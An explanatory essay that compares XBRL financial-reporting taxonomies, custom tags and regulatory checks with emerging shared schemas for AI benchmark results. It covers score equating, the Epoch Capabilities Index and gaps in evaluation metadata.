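XBRL's later formula rules can do this. They select facts from a report, calculate with them and compare the result with a reported value. XBRL International's *All Documents by Area* lists these rules among its finished specifications, along with rules that check whether a required fact exists. A rule for the science test would accept a headline score of 76.9% and reject one of 60%, unless the developer had filed the 60% under the concept for equally weighted subjects.

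XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 2.0* (2019) acknowledges that formula rules are much harder to read than calculation links. A weight of −1 clearly shows that costs reduce profit, but a formula is a small program. Developers could keep the program short by reporting counts as well as percentages. Calculation links would then add up the questions and the correct answers, and the formula would only have to divide total correct answers by total questions. XBRL International describes a similar split in Citigroup's accounts, where loan volumes and interest revenue add up across regions but average interest rates don't.

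Missing results can also distort averages. If a developer leaves out physics, the model's average over questions rises to 80%, and its average over subjects rises to 75%. Missing items are a problem in financial accounts too, because software can't always determine whether they are zero or unknown. A rule requiring a result for every subject would catch the omission if the taxonomy listed the subjects.

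### Definition links

Definition links record how the meanings of concepts are related. A general-special link connects a broad concept to a narrower one, such as "postal code" to the American "ZIP code". XBRL requires any valid value for the narrow concept to be valid for the broad one in the same context.

An AI taxonomy could use these links to connect a general "attack success rate" to narrower rates for particular kinds of request or methods of attack. Someone looking for attack success rates would then find all of them, including any that a laboratory had added as extensions. European rules already require companies to link their extensions to the shared taxonomy. The general concept would have to mean "an attack success rate of some kind" to satisfy XBRL's rule, because a 40% success rate on requests about weapons doesn't mean a 40% success rate on all requests. The rate over all requests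 is an average, so relating it to the narrower rates requires a formula.

A requires-element link makes one fact compulsory when another is present. This would be useful for uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with a stated alternative, such as an internet search. An uplift figure is hard to interpret without the comparison group's results, and the link would let software flag any file that left them out. But XBRL doesn't require the two facts to have the same context, so results from a different study's comparison group would pass if they were in the same file. A formula rule could require both facts to come from the same study and task.

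An essence-alias link states that two concepts mean the same thing. One airline might report its "planes" and another its "aircraft". The taxonomy treats one concept as the main one and the other as its alias. If a report contains both in the same context, their values must agree after rounding. In XBRL International's example, two aliases have the values 110 and 99. These conflict if both are accurate to two significant figures, but agree if both are accurate to one, since each then rounds to 100.

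The standard links are too coarse even for accountants, so XBRL International's *Accounting semantics arcroles 1.0* (2023) proposes eight more kinds, including one that attaches a trait such as "current" to a concept. A rule could then stop a company from adding a non-current asset to its current assets. An AI taxonomy could have traits for "higher is better" and "lower is better", to stop people from averaging a model's accuracy with its attack success rate. Taxonomy authors can also invent their own kinds of link, but they define these in ordinary prose, and software can't act on a new kind until someone programs it to.

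### Aliases between tests

"Planes" and "aircraft" are aliases because the people who write the definitions decide that they are, and no airline's accounts could prove them wrong. But a claim that two AI tests measure the same ability is a prediction about how models will score on them, and the scores may show that it is wrong. Two good chemistry exams may also differ in difficulty, so that 70% on one corresponds to 55% on the other. Such a pair would fail XBRL's alias rule, which requires equal values. Comparing results from the two exams would require a conversion between their scores and evidence that the conversion works.

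Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities, have this problem whenever an exam comes in several versions. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) distinguishes equating from linking more generally. Any conversion between the scores of two tests is a link, but only a conversion that makes the scores interchangeable counts as equating. The usual requirements are strict:

- Both tests measure the same ability.
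- They are equally reliable.
- Converting a score to the other test's scale and back returns the original score.
- It makes no difference to candidates which test they take.
- The same conversion works for every group of candidates.

Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) explains the fourth requirement with a reading test. If two children get the same score, their teachers should be able to draw the same conclusions about them, even if the children answered almost entirely different questions. Brennan, a measurement specialist at the University of Iowa, adds that the last two requirements depend largely on test developers' decisions. Exam boards can write two versions of a test to the same plan, but most AI benchmarks come from separate teams with no common plan, and developers usually care which ones they report.

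Evidence for a conversion between two AI tests would have to start with models evaluated on both. If one group of models were evaluated on the first test and another group on the second, nobody could tell whether a gap in scores came from the tests or the models. Each test's harness and other conditions would also have to stay the same throughout.

The conversion should then be stable across developers, so that one worked out from OpenAI's models also predicts the scores of Anthropic's and Google's. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) proposed measures of how much a conversion varies between groups of people. *Measuring Subpopulation Invariance in Test Equating with Equivalence Testing* points out that some variation is normal even between versions of the same exam. The useful question is therefore how much variation would change a decision.

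The two tests should also rank models in the same order. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

A correlation of 0.73 is weaker agreement than it may sound. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation rank almost one pair of models in four in opposite orders. Some of the agreement also comes from including models released years apart, since almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Buyers usually choose between models released a few months apart, for which the rankings are less likely to match.

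### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI links dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and resembles the item response theory that exam boards use to compare students who took different exams.

The method gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

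$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the published scores at once. Scores from models that have taken several benchmarks place those benchmarks on the same scale. If many models took benchmarks 1 and 2, and many others took benchmarks 2 and 3, the software can estimate how hard benchmark 3 is compared with benchmark 1.

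Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The current index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them.

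Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the original ARC-AGI, a puzzle test from the series that led to ARC-AGI-3. The two benchmarks are equally difficult.

| Index value | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI has the steeper slope (0.21, against 0.08 for WeirdML), so its scores change faster as models improve. We can turn this into a direct conversion between any two benchmarks by solving the equation for $C_m$ on the first and substituting the result into the second:

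$$\ln\frac{s_2}{1-s_2} = \frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1}\,\ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1} + \alpha_2\,(D_1 - D_2).$$

For example, a model that scores 70% on WeirdML should score about 90% on ARC-AGI. The conversion also works in reverse, which equating two tests requires. XBRL could store the conversion as a formula rule and each benchmark's slope and difficulty as reported facts.

The result would still be only an expected score. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the method explains 71% of the variation between models on average. The rest includes noise and real differences between model families. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

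Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same pattern in a separate analysis. One general factor accounted for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. A second, much weaker factor combined good results on agentic tasks with poor results on vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. This factor was only borderline significant. But if it is real, a coding benchmark and a vision benchmark fail the requirement that conversions work for every group, because no single conversion between them will suit every developer's models.

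The index is useful for tracking progress over years, as individual benchmarks become too easy, and for estimating how a model would do on a test it hasn't taken. A developer shouldn't file such an estimate as a test result. If a safety framework requires stronger safeguards above a certain score on a biology test, an index value can't establish whether the model has reached that score. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low index value despite being very capable in their field, and a model trained for biology could be one of them.

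An index value would also need its own context, with fields for the calculation date and the set of benchmarks. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift even if nobody has retested the model. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the index, which includes hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models and tests connect these benchmarks to the public data, so Anthropic named its version the "Anthropic ECI" and warned readers not to compare it directly with Epoch AI's.

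General-special links could improve the index in return. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, their method counts the halves as two benchmarks and so gives them twice the weight. The method also can't correct for the different scaffolds behind many of the scores that Epoch AI collects from elsewhere. Software could use the links to identify such halves and use contexts to identify the scaffolds.

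### What a reference link could cite

XBRL has separate reference types for a concept's definition, its measurement and examples of its use. AI developers could already fill in the measurement reference precisely by citing the version of the evaluation harness, a hash of the questions and the instructions to the grader. An example reference could point to a set of graded answers.

The definition reference is harder. The paper that introduced the benchmark is the obvious source, but it only describes what its writers did. They may change the test later, and other laboratories don't have to follow them. Anthropic's system card cites both Ho and colleagues' paper and Epoch AI's index, and explains where its own version differs. A reader can learn the method from these sources but can't recalculate Anthropic's figures without the internal benchmarks. Guides from government bodies such as NIST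 and NAAIMES cover good testing practice, so they would be better references for how to measure something than for what a word like "harmful" means.

XBRL allows concepts that have no outside source. A reference may not contain the text of a definition, so any wording a concept still needs goes into a documentation label inside the taxonomy. XBRL International states that XBRL "does not change or set new accounting" standards. But if a documentation label is the only definition an AI concept has, the people who wrote the label have set the standard.

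## What tagging did for the comparability of company accounts

American companies have had to tag their accounts since 2009, and European companies followed about a decade later. Tagging accounts is the longest trial of whether a shared taxonomy makes numbers comparable, and it started with an advantage because accountants had already written most of the definitions. Even so, companies kept creating their own tags, and studies disagree about whether their accounts became easier to compare.

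### Custom tags in the United States

Under the SEC's 2009 rule, a company must create its own tag "if and only if an appropriate tag does not exist" in the standard list. It cannot create one just because it dislikes the standard label. The SEC gave the example of a company that has always called a line "gross margin". The company should use the standard tag for "gross profit", which means the same thing.

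The SEC acknowledged from the start that custom tags could make companies harder to compare, since a tag that one company invents appears only in its own filings.

SEC staff measure how often companies create their own tags by calculating the custom share of each company's line-item tags, then averaging it across all companies. Line items are the things a company reports, such as revenue, as opposed to headings or the names of regions. According to the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), the average was 18% in 2017 and 2018 and 17% in 2019. In 2020 it rose to between 19% and 21%, depending on company size. The latest figures, from XBRL US (2025), are 18% for 2023 and 17% for 2024.

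The SEC's figures for 2019 and 2024 count different things, even though they have the same name and seem to show the same rate. The SEC left out text-related tags up to its 2020 analysis, but its description of the method has not included that exclusion since 2021.

The rates for foreign companies that report under international accounting standards (IFRS) are also easy to misread. The SEC's *IFRS* (2024) gives two, one for the main financial statements and one that also covers the notes, where companies explain the figures.

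| Accounting standards | Part of the report | 2017 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Statements and notes | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| American | Statements only | 9% | – | – |
| International | Statements and notes | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| International | Statements only | 16% | 19% | 21% |

The American 17% for 2019 should be compared with the 42%, not with the foreign 19%, which would wrongly suggest that the two groups use custom tags about equally often. XBRL International says extensions are needed because IFRS gives companies a good deal of freedom over which lines to show in their statements.

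### How many custom tags were unnecessary?

A custom tag does no harm if the company has something unusual to report. In *Flex or Break?*, Debreceny and colleagues studied custom tags (extensions) in a subset of the filings from April 2009 to June 2010, the first year of the mandate. They found that 40% of the extensions were unnecessary because the standard taxonomy already had a concept with the same meaning. Another 21% combined or split existing concepts. New concepts made up 30%, although many were variations on existing ones.

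Larger companies seem to have improved with practice. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014) examined companies whose tags were more than 50% custom, excluding industries such as insurance where high rates are normal. The larger companies in this group generally had good reasons for their custom tags. Many had copied the definition of a similar standard tag and changed only the necessary words, so a reader could see how the two concepts differed.

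Smaller companies made up 96% of the group, and they often created a tag when a standard one was available. The SEC had expected the opposite, since small companies tend to have simpler accounts. The software was part of the explanation. Three filing services handled 64% of these smaller companies' reports, so a high rate of custom tags could reflect a company's choice of supplier more than anything unusual about its business. AI developers could run into the same problem if their evaluation harnesses exported results under custom names instead of standard ones.

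Companies were still using some unnecessary custom tags in October 2024, when XBRL International relayed an SEC reminder to avoid them for credit losses, a common item.

Researchers have since tried to restore comparability. *FinTagging* (2025) describes a project that compared the wording of nearly 200,000 custom tags with the standard list and found plausible standard equivalents for a substantial share. Someone must still decide whether the matched tags mean the same thing.

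Even one company's accounts can be hard to follow from year to year, because the company may change the tag on a line. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) matches tags across years using the prior-year figures that each report repeats for comparison. If a 2024 figure reappears in the 2025 report under a new tag, the two tags probably belong to the same line. The method also uses units, dates and the sums that each filing declares, and it needs no dictionary of related tags. It could work on system cards that reprint the previous model's scores, but not if the developer had rerun the old model under new settings.

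### Did the accounts become more comparable?

Accounting researchers usually call two companies' accounts comparable if similar events would produce similar figures in both. The best-known result comes from *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* (Dhole, Lobo and colleagues, 2015), which found that comparability fell in the first years after the mandate and was lower among companies that used more extensions.

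The timing alone is weak evidence against the tags, since the same years followed a financial crisis. A comparison of two expenses is more informative. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of something like a machine over the years of its use, was as comparable after the mandate as before, but selling, general and administrative expense, a broad category, became less comparable. Dhole and colleagues link the change to how much discretion companies have in measuring an item. Both expenses have standard tags, so having one was evidently not enough to keep an item comparable. Most AI safety measures are closer to the administrative expense than to depreciation in how much discretion they allow.

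*Impact of XBRL on Financial Statement Structural Comparability* reports the opposite result, a significant and consistent improvement in comparability after the mandate, but it measures the structure of the statements. Both findings could be right, because two companies might show the same lines in the same order and still put different costs under "administrative expense".

*A Measure of Financial Statement Benchmarking* (Hoitash, Hoitash and colleagues, 2023) scored pairs of companies by how many line items they had in common. The scores were related to which companies analysts and company boards chose as similar enough for comparison. Comparing the lists of tests that AI developers report could likewise show which developers examine the same risks, even if their test results were not comparable.

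Other researchers have asked whether tagged data helps financial analysts forecast companies' profits. They measure forecast error, the gap between the forecast and the profit the company later reports, and dispersion, how much analysts disagree. *Can XBRL detailed tagging of footnotes improve financial analysts’ information environment?* found that both fell after the SEC required detailed tags in the notes.

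More surprisingly, custom tags also seem to help. According to *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion*, analysts' forecasts were more accurate and closer together for companies with more custom tags. A complicated business may need more custom tags and also be harder to forecast, so a simple correlation could mislead. To address this, the study used instrumental variables, a technique for separating the effect of the tags from the circumstances that lead companies to create them.

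The benefit came from extensions in the notes. In the main statements, more extensions were associated with slightly larger errors. This makes sense if extensions in the notes mostly describe things specific to the company, while those in the main statements more often replace a standard concept that would have been adequate.

*The Association between Extensions in XBRL Disclosures and Financial Information Environment* measured how closely investors' information reflected what companies had reported. Extensions were associated with poorer information in the early years of XBRL and with better information later. The unnecessary tags from the first year may partly explain the early result.

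These findings are compatible with a loss of comparability, because forecasting concerns one company at a time. A company's custom tag for an unusual kind of lease can help an analyst who follows that company closely but be useless to someone comparing 500 companies. Banning custom tags would therefore remove information as well as clutter. Similarly, a developer's own test of a new danger might be the most informative result in its system card, even though no other developer has a score to compare with it.

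### Anchoring

European regulators allow extensions but require companies to relate them to the standard taxonomy. This requirement is in the European Single Electronic Format (ESEF), the rules for the annual reports of companies listed in Europe. Under an annex to those rules, *Marking up and filing rules* (2019), a company should look for the standard concept with the closest accounting meaning and, if several seem to fit, choose the narrowest. It creates an extension only if the closest concept would misrepresent what it is reporting. It must then anchor the extension by linking it to the standard concept with the closest wider meaning.

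XBRL International gives the example of an airline that lists "flight equipment (excluding aircraft)" on its balance sheet. The taxonomy has no such concept. The right anchor is "property, plant and equipment", because "other property, plant and equipment" covers only what the company does not list separately, and "non-current assets" is far too broad.

Some extensions combine several standard concepts. For example, a company may report "share capital and share premium" as one figure, while the taxonomy has a separate concept for each. The company then anchors the extension to a wider concept, the equity that belongs to the parent company's owners, and to two narrower ones, issued capital and share premium. Companies needn't anchor a subtotal of other items in the same statement, or detailed tags that they add voluntarily to the notes.

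Anchors don't make an extension itself comparable with anything, but they let analysts compare a broader total that includes it. The airline's flight equipment is part of its property, plant and equipment, so an analyst can add it to the other items under that heading and compare the total with another airline's. Test scores don't add up this way. If an AI laboratory anchored the score on its own test of wet-lab troubleshooting to a general "biology score", the link wouldn't show what the model would have scored on a standard biology test.

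The links also help the people who maintain the taxonomy. In XBRL International's *Enhancing Comparability with Anchoring* (2024), a task force looked at 3,100 European reports from 2021, found more than 900 extensions anchored to "Equity", and grouped them by the wording of their labels. In one group, several companies had separately created a concept for "hybrid capital". Taxonomy authors can consider adding such a concept to the standard list after removing extensions that duplicate an existing concept or conflict with accounting standards.

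This might be the most useful feature for AI results, because developers invent tests faster than a committee could define them. Free-text fields in an AI schema would need similar links before anyone could sort their contents.

### Checking the file, the tags and the accounts

A company's report can have errors in its format, its tags or the accounts themselves. National regulators in Europe check all three, and the *Report on 2025 Corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, collects their results. An "action" here means a regulator required a correction, either immediately or in a future report.

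| What regulators checked | Companies | Action rate | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the file | 2,995 | 9% | Part of the report is an image that software can't read |
| Tags | 613 | 13% | Goodwill is under a tag for intangible assets other than goodwill |
| Accounts | 582 | 41% | A test of whether an asset has lost value contains a mathematical error |

The format checks led to 266 actions, and in 209 of them the company had to submit or publish its report again. The 9% figure reflects what regulators do as much as what companies do. France and the Netherlands took 165 of the actions and Germany took none. ESMA warns that countries use different measures and that national law rules some of them out.

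Regulators took action against 80 of the 613 companies over their tags, mostly by asking for a correction in the next report. The errors included wrong concepts, missing tags, wrong signs, numbers on the wrong scale, and vague extension names that readers could confuse with standard concepts.

Regulators examined more closely the balance sheets of 88 companies picked for risk, so the results don't represent companies in general. Twelve had used a tag that didn't match the item. One had put a dimension for related parties, such as a director's family, on every line of the balance sheet. Another ten had tagged an item one way in the balance sheet and another way in the notes.

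Extensions caused less trouble. Six companies had created an extension where a standard concept would have done, including one for "other reserves", which is itself a standard concept. Three had chosen bad anchors, some of them left over from the previous year's file. None had used too many extensions. These results can't be compared directly with the first American filings, where 40% of extensions were unnecessary, because the American figure counts extensions and the European one counts companies.

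Software can catch some of these errors. A committee of XBRL US publishes its automatic checks as open source, and validators such as Arelle can run them on a filing. If a company uses the "retained earnings" tag twice in the same context with two different amounts, as one in the European sample did, a program can find the conflict by comparing the amounts. The misplaced goodwill is harder to find because the file may be consistent throughout, so someone has to read the line and know what it contains.

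*How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) notes that a contest for AI systems uses the output of these checks as its answer key. A system that reproduces the key has matched a program's output, and no human has judged whether the answers are right.

A number can be tagged correctly and still be wrong. A company can value a factory at twice its worth, choose the correct concept, unit and date, and pass every check on the file and the tags. Of the 240 actions over the accounts themselves, 87 concerned how companies had recognised, measured or presented items, and 153 concerned only what they had disclosed. Regulators choose which companies to examine partly by risk, so the 41% doesn't mean that two in five listed companies have faulty accounts.

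AI results need the same three checks. A system card could have an entry in every required field and the right concept tag on its jailbreak test, but the attack success rate would still be wrong if the grader had marked harmful replies as harmless. Someone would have to read the replies to find the error.

### Sustainability reports

Financial accounts are too favorable a comparison for AI evaluations, because accounting definitions are old. Sustainability reports, which cover topics such as pollution and working conditions, are a closer match. Some large European companies first reported under a common set of standards for the 2024 financial year, and the European Commission is already revising those standards.

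EFRAG, which drafts the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, studied 905 reports for 2025. Each company decides for itself which topics are material, meaning important enough to report on. About 28% started from a long list of possible issues and narrowed it down, 5% started from their business model and their competitors, and 67% combined the two approaches. On average, companies found 6.4 of the ten topics material. When a topic is missing from a report, the company may have no problem in that area, or it may have set a different threshold for what counts as material.

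The term "gender pay gap" can cover different measures. Companies reported an average gap of 14.3% in favour of men, without adjusting for the jobs people do or the countries they work in. Only 12% of companies also reported a figure adjusted for such differences. A company that pays men and women equally for the same job can still have a large unadjusted gap if most of its managers are men.

EFRAG used a generative AI system to answer 18 questions about the reports, and people checked samples of the answers. Analysts can therefore collect a lot of information from untagged documents, which weakens one of the original arguments for tagging. But when two reports mention a "pay gap", an AI system still has to determine which pay gap each company means.

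Regulators have disagreed about whether to wait for stable definitions. ESMA has paused its work on tags for sustainability reports while the standards are being revised, but regulators are already checking the content of the reports. According to Paperjam, they took action against 109 companies in 2025, an action rate of 30%.

XBRL International's *Full speed ahead as India leads on digital sustainability reporting* reports that India's securities regulator has required the 1,000 largest listed companies to file sustainability data in XBRL since the 2022–23 financial year. The taxonomy has 1,406 reportable items, 224 of them environmental, according to an article in Business Today (2026). Banks, software firms and steel makers all report against the same list. As a result, according to the article, companies in low-impact industries fill their forms with "N/A", while the list misses important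 risks in high-impact ones.

An AI taxonomy could easily have the same problem. If it required a long list of tests, a company that makes a small translation model would leave many entries blank, and the list might still omit the most worrying ability of a new frontier model.

### What finance had before it had tags

Binz and Roulstone (2022), in *Did the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 Increase Accounting Comparability?*, found that the law made American companies' accounting more similar, both within industries and between them. Companies reported on paper at the time, and the SEC's tagging rule came 75 years later, so this improvement did not depend on tagging.

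Common definitions were not enough either. In a post on the LSE blogs, researchers report that comparability improved only marginally overall when companies in many countries had to adopt IFRS. The gains were concentrated among companies with strong incentives to comply. Hand-collected data from Germany and Italy showed that companies that followed the rules more closely had more comparable accounts.

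By 2009, American companies had detailed accounting rules, a regulator that could enforce them and auditors who knew them. The SEC could therefore tell a company that its "gross margin" was the taxonomy's "gross profit". Accountants agreed on what both terms meant, so the company had no serious argument for creating its own tag. But if two AI laboratories disagree about which replies count as a successful jailbreak, each has a reasonable case for creating one.

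## Shared schemas for AI evaluation results

AI researchers have built shared formats without first agreeing on definitions. The two most ambitious come from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits. Every Eval Ever, the source of several earlier examples, launched in February 2026 and includes a format and a collection of results. Evaluation Cards adds descriptions of the benchmarks and flags gaps in the reporting. Smaller projects each handle one task, such as showing scores on a model's web page or defining the measures that radiologists use.

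### What a record contains

An Every Eval Ever record is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and covers one run of one model. Batzner and colleagues divide it into five blocks:

- Source: who produced the result, and whether it comes from a test run or a published page
- Model: its name and developer, and the hosted service or local software that ran it
- Configuration: settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of a reply
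- Results: each score, with its measure, range, direction and margin of error
- Individual answers: the prompts, replies and scores for each question, in an optional second file

The first four blocks serve the same purpose as an XBRL fact and its context. The source block also records the tester's relationship to the developer, which would rarely be useful in company accounts because a company reports its own profit. Anyone can test a public AI model, and the developer has the most to gain from choosing settings that make it look good.

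The fifth block lets other researchers do their own analysis. Batzner's group used it to estimate how hard each question is in three tests, which can't be done from average scores. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA.

Some formats record more than this. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log of every run. UK AISI's *eval logs* lists the contents, including the task, the model's settings, the token counts and every question with the model's output and score. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that prints the schema of these files, so that other programs can read them. The log is closer to a company's ledger than to its published accounts because it has nearly all the detail an auditor could want. However, it is only available for tests run in Inspect.

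Community Evals, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, requires much less information. It shows scores on a model's page. A valid entry needs only a dataset, a task and a value, and test conditions go into an optional notes field as ordinary text, such as "no-tools".

The entries don't have to state a unit either. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives an example value of 0.412 for GPQA, while EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* gives one of 96.8 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The first is presumably a proportion and the second has to be a percentage. Software can guess the scale from the size of the number in these cases, but a value of 0.9 could mean 90% or 0.9%. XBRL prevents this confusion by requiring filers to report 75% as 0.75.

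### Free-form details, converters and validation

Batzner's group made a field standard in Every Eval Ever if at least one harness or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and other people could probably supply it. The group put everything else in a free-form field called "additional_details" or left it out.

The free-form additional details field takes the place of XBRL's extensions, but it has less structure. A company that creates an XBRL extension must give it a datatype, so software can at least distinguish a sum of money from a date. Contributors can put anything into additional details, including important information. For example, the converter for the LM Evaluation Harness uses it to record the number of worked examples in the prompt. A program that reads only the standard fields could therefore treat a test with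 eight worked examples and a test with none as the same.

Converters are the main reason the collection grew so quickly. The project has them for three popular harnesses (HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect), and volunteers have written others for public leaderboards. Contributors therefore don't have to rerun evaluations. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the collection would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model, assuming 1,000 short questions per benchmark and no agentic tests.

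Conversion involves some guesswork. The LM Evaluation Harness often stores a model's settings as one string, which the converter splits using rules of thumb. The converter also looks up each score's range in a table of known measures and leaves the range blank if the measure isn't there.

Software then checks each submission for missing required fields, wrong datatypes and values outside the permitted lists. The configuration block is optional, so a record without a temperature is still valid. IBM Research, which helps lead the project, says contributors may leave fields blank so that useful data isn't lost.

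Even a required field can be uninformative, because the schema accepts "unknown" for the harness and its version. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a list of comments on the schema from July 2026, contributors had not settled whether "unknown" suits every kind of field. One suggested that people who test with their own code should enter "custom" as the harness, and another preferred "unknown". The two words shouldn't be interchangeable, because a tester who wrote the code knows what it does and could publish it, while someone copying a score from a leaderboard may have no way to find out.

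### Two scores for the same model

The MMLU dispute mentioned earlier concerned Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7% with one harness and 48.8% with another. Every Eval Ever keeps both scores, and the validator doesn't flag them as likely duplicates because each record includes the harness. If someone submitted a third score without naming the harness, the validator would accept the record with a warning, and analysts could filter it out.

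Accepted records never change. To correct one, a contributor has to submit a new record, and the old one stays in the collection with a pointer to its replacement. Maintainers can mark a record as retracted or disputed. Batzner and colleagues imagine a developer who complains that a leaderboard tested its agent with an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the leaderboard's result, mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new one. Analysts then need each record's complete context to decide which records to compare.

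The tool that copies Every Eval Ever results to Community Evals looks for an existing score with the same dataset and task, and reports a "score_conflict" if the numbers differ. It would report a conflict between the two LLaMA scores because it doesn't compare harnesses. A developer can also hide results on its own model's page, so the scores shown there may be selected to favour the model.

Even the word "verified" has two meanings. On Hugging Face, a "verified" badge means that the evaluation ran on the site's own computing service using Inspect. The EvalEval Coalition gives a "verified checkmark" to results that an organisation submits through its own account, which is evidence of who submitted the result but not of how the test ran.

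### Names in place of definitions

An Every Eval Ever contributor types the name of the evaluation rather than choosing a concept from a published list, and can add a measure ID and a short description, such as "Accuracy on GPQA Diamond multiple-choice questions". None of these has to refer to a shared definition.

The measure ID drew 9 of the 79 comments still open in the July review, more than any other field. Another complaint was that the schema doesn't distinguish an average across a whole suite of tests, such as the "mean win rate" HELM reports for a model, from a score on a single benchmark. The contributor who raised the problem had to write software that guesses which is which.

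Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to sort the results out afterwards. They place each score in a hierarchy with five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the test | Advanced maths |
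| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The example is a score of 0.994 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which someone might otherwise report just as its result "on MATH". The hierarchy also helps with averages. In a HELM record with five benchmark scores and their mean, the software labels the mean as a summary and leaves it out of general rankings. It also keeps HELM's "COT correct", the share of correct answers when the model reasons step by step, separate from ordinary accuracy.

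To put each score in the right place, the software has to recognise the names of the model, measure and benchmark. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of its matches by hand and found that it was right for 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of measures and 77.4% of benchmarks. It would probably do worse on new data, because the group had refined its matching rules on the same collection. An XBRL filer can also choose the wrong concept, as the European checks showed, but the filer knows what the number is supposed to represent.

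*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes 27 questions about who made a benchmark, what it measures, how its data is organised, how scoring works and how reliable it is. Many system cards could then refer to one factsheet, much as many XBRL facts point to one concept. A factsheet describes the test and does not include any model's results.

Most of the answers are meant for human readers, so mistakes can go unnoticed. The group defines a "large" benchmark as one with 100,000 to a million examples and a "very large" one as anything bigger. Its sample factsheet for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, lists 14 million images but puts the benchmark in the "large" category. A simple XBRL-style rule would catch the mismatch if the number and the category had separate fields.

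Radiologists have gone furthest with formal definitions. The 207 performance measures mentioned earlier come from ROADMAP, a vocabulary maintained by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Each measure has a definition and citations to authoritative sources, and many have a formula, synonyms and upper and lower limits. For example, "sensitivity" and "recall" are alternative names for the true positive rate, the share of real cases that a test detects. A reader or a program can find the same entry under any of the three names.

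RSNA's *Radiology Ontology of AI Datasets, Models and Projects* (ROADMAP, 2026) also connects each measure to the kind of performance it assesses, such as classification or fairness. It lists 647 classes, including terms for describing models and datasets, with some labels in Spanish and Chinese. It is written in OWL, a standard language for stating how concepts are related, so software can search it and draw simple inferences.

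As in accounting, the definitions came before the machine-readable files. Medical statisticians had long since agreed on formulas for most of these measures.

### How much is missing

By May 2026, Every Eval Ever covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 reporting formats. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often contributors had filled in each field, giving every format equal weight:

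| Field | Average share filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Measure ID | 77% |
| Number of questions or samples | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum reply length | 23% |

Only about 2% of results include the inference platform, much lower than the average across formats, because the formats with the most results rarely include it. IBM Research reports that model providers named the platform 2% of the time and disclosed settings like temperature less than 25% of the time. The first figure is an average over results and the second an average over formats, so temperature looks far better documented than the platform. When both are averaged over formats, the platform is better documented.

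Reuel and colleagues used Evaluation Cards to audit a broader set of 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their software calculates four signals.

| Signal | Question | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record have the basic settings for a rerun? | 96.5% of results lack at least one |
| Completeness | How many of 28 descriptive fields are filled? | 10.7% for the median benchmark |
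| Provenance | Who reported the score? | 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs have only one reporter |
| Comparability | Do scores differ by more than 5% of the scale? | 51.9% of 181 groups do when several organisations report the same measure |

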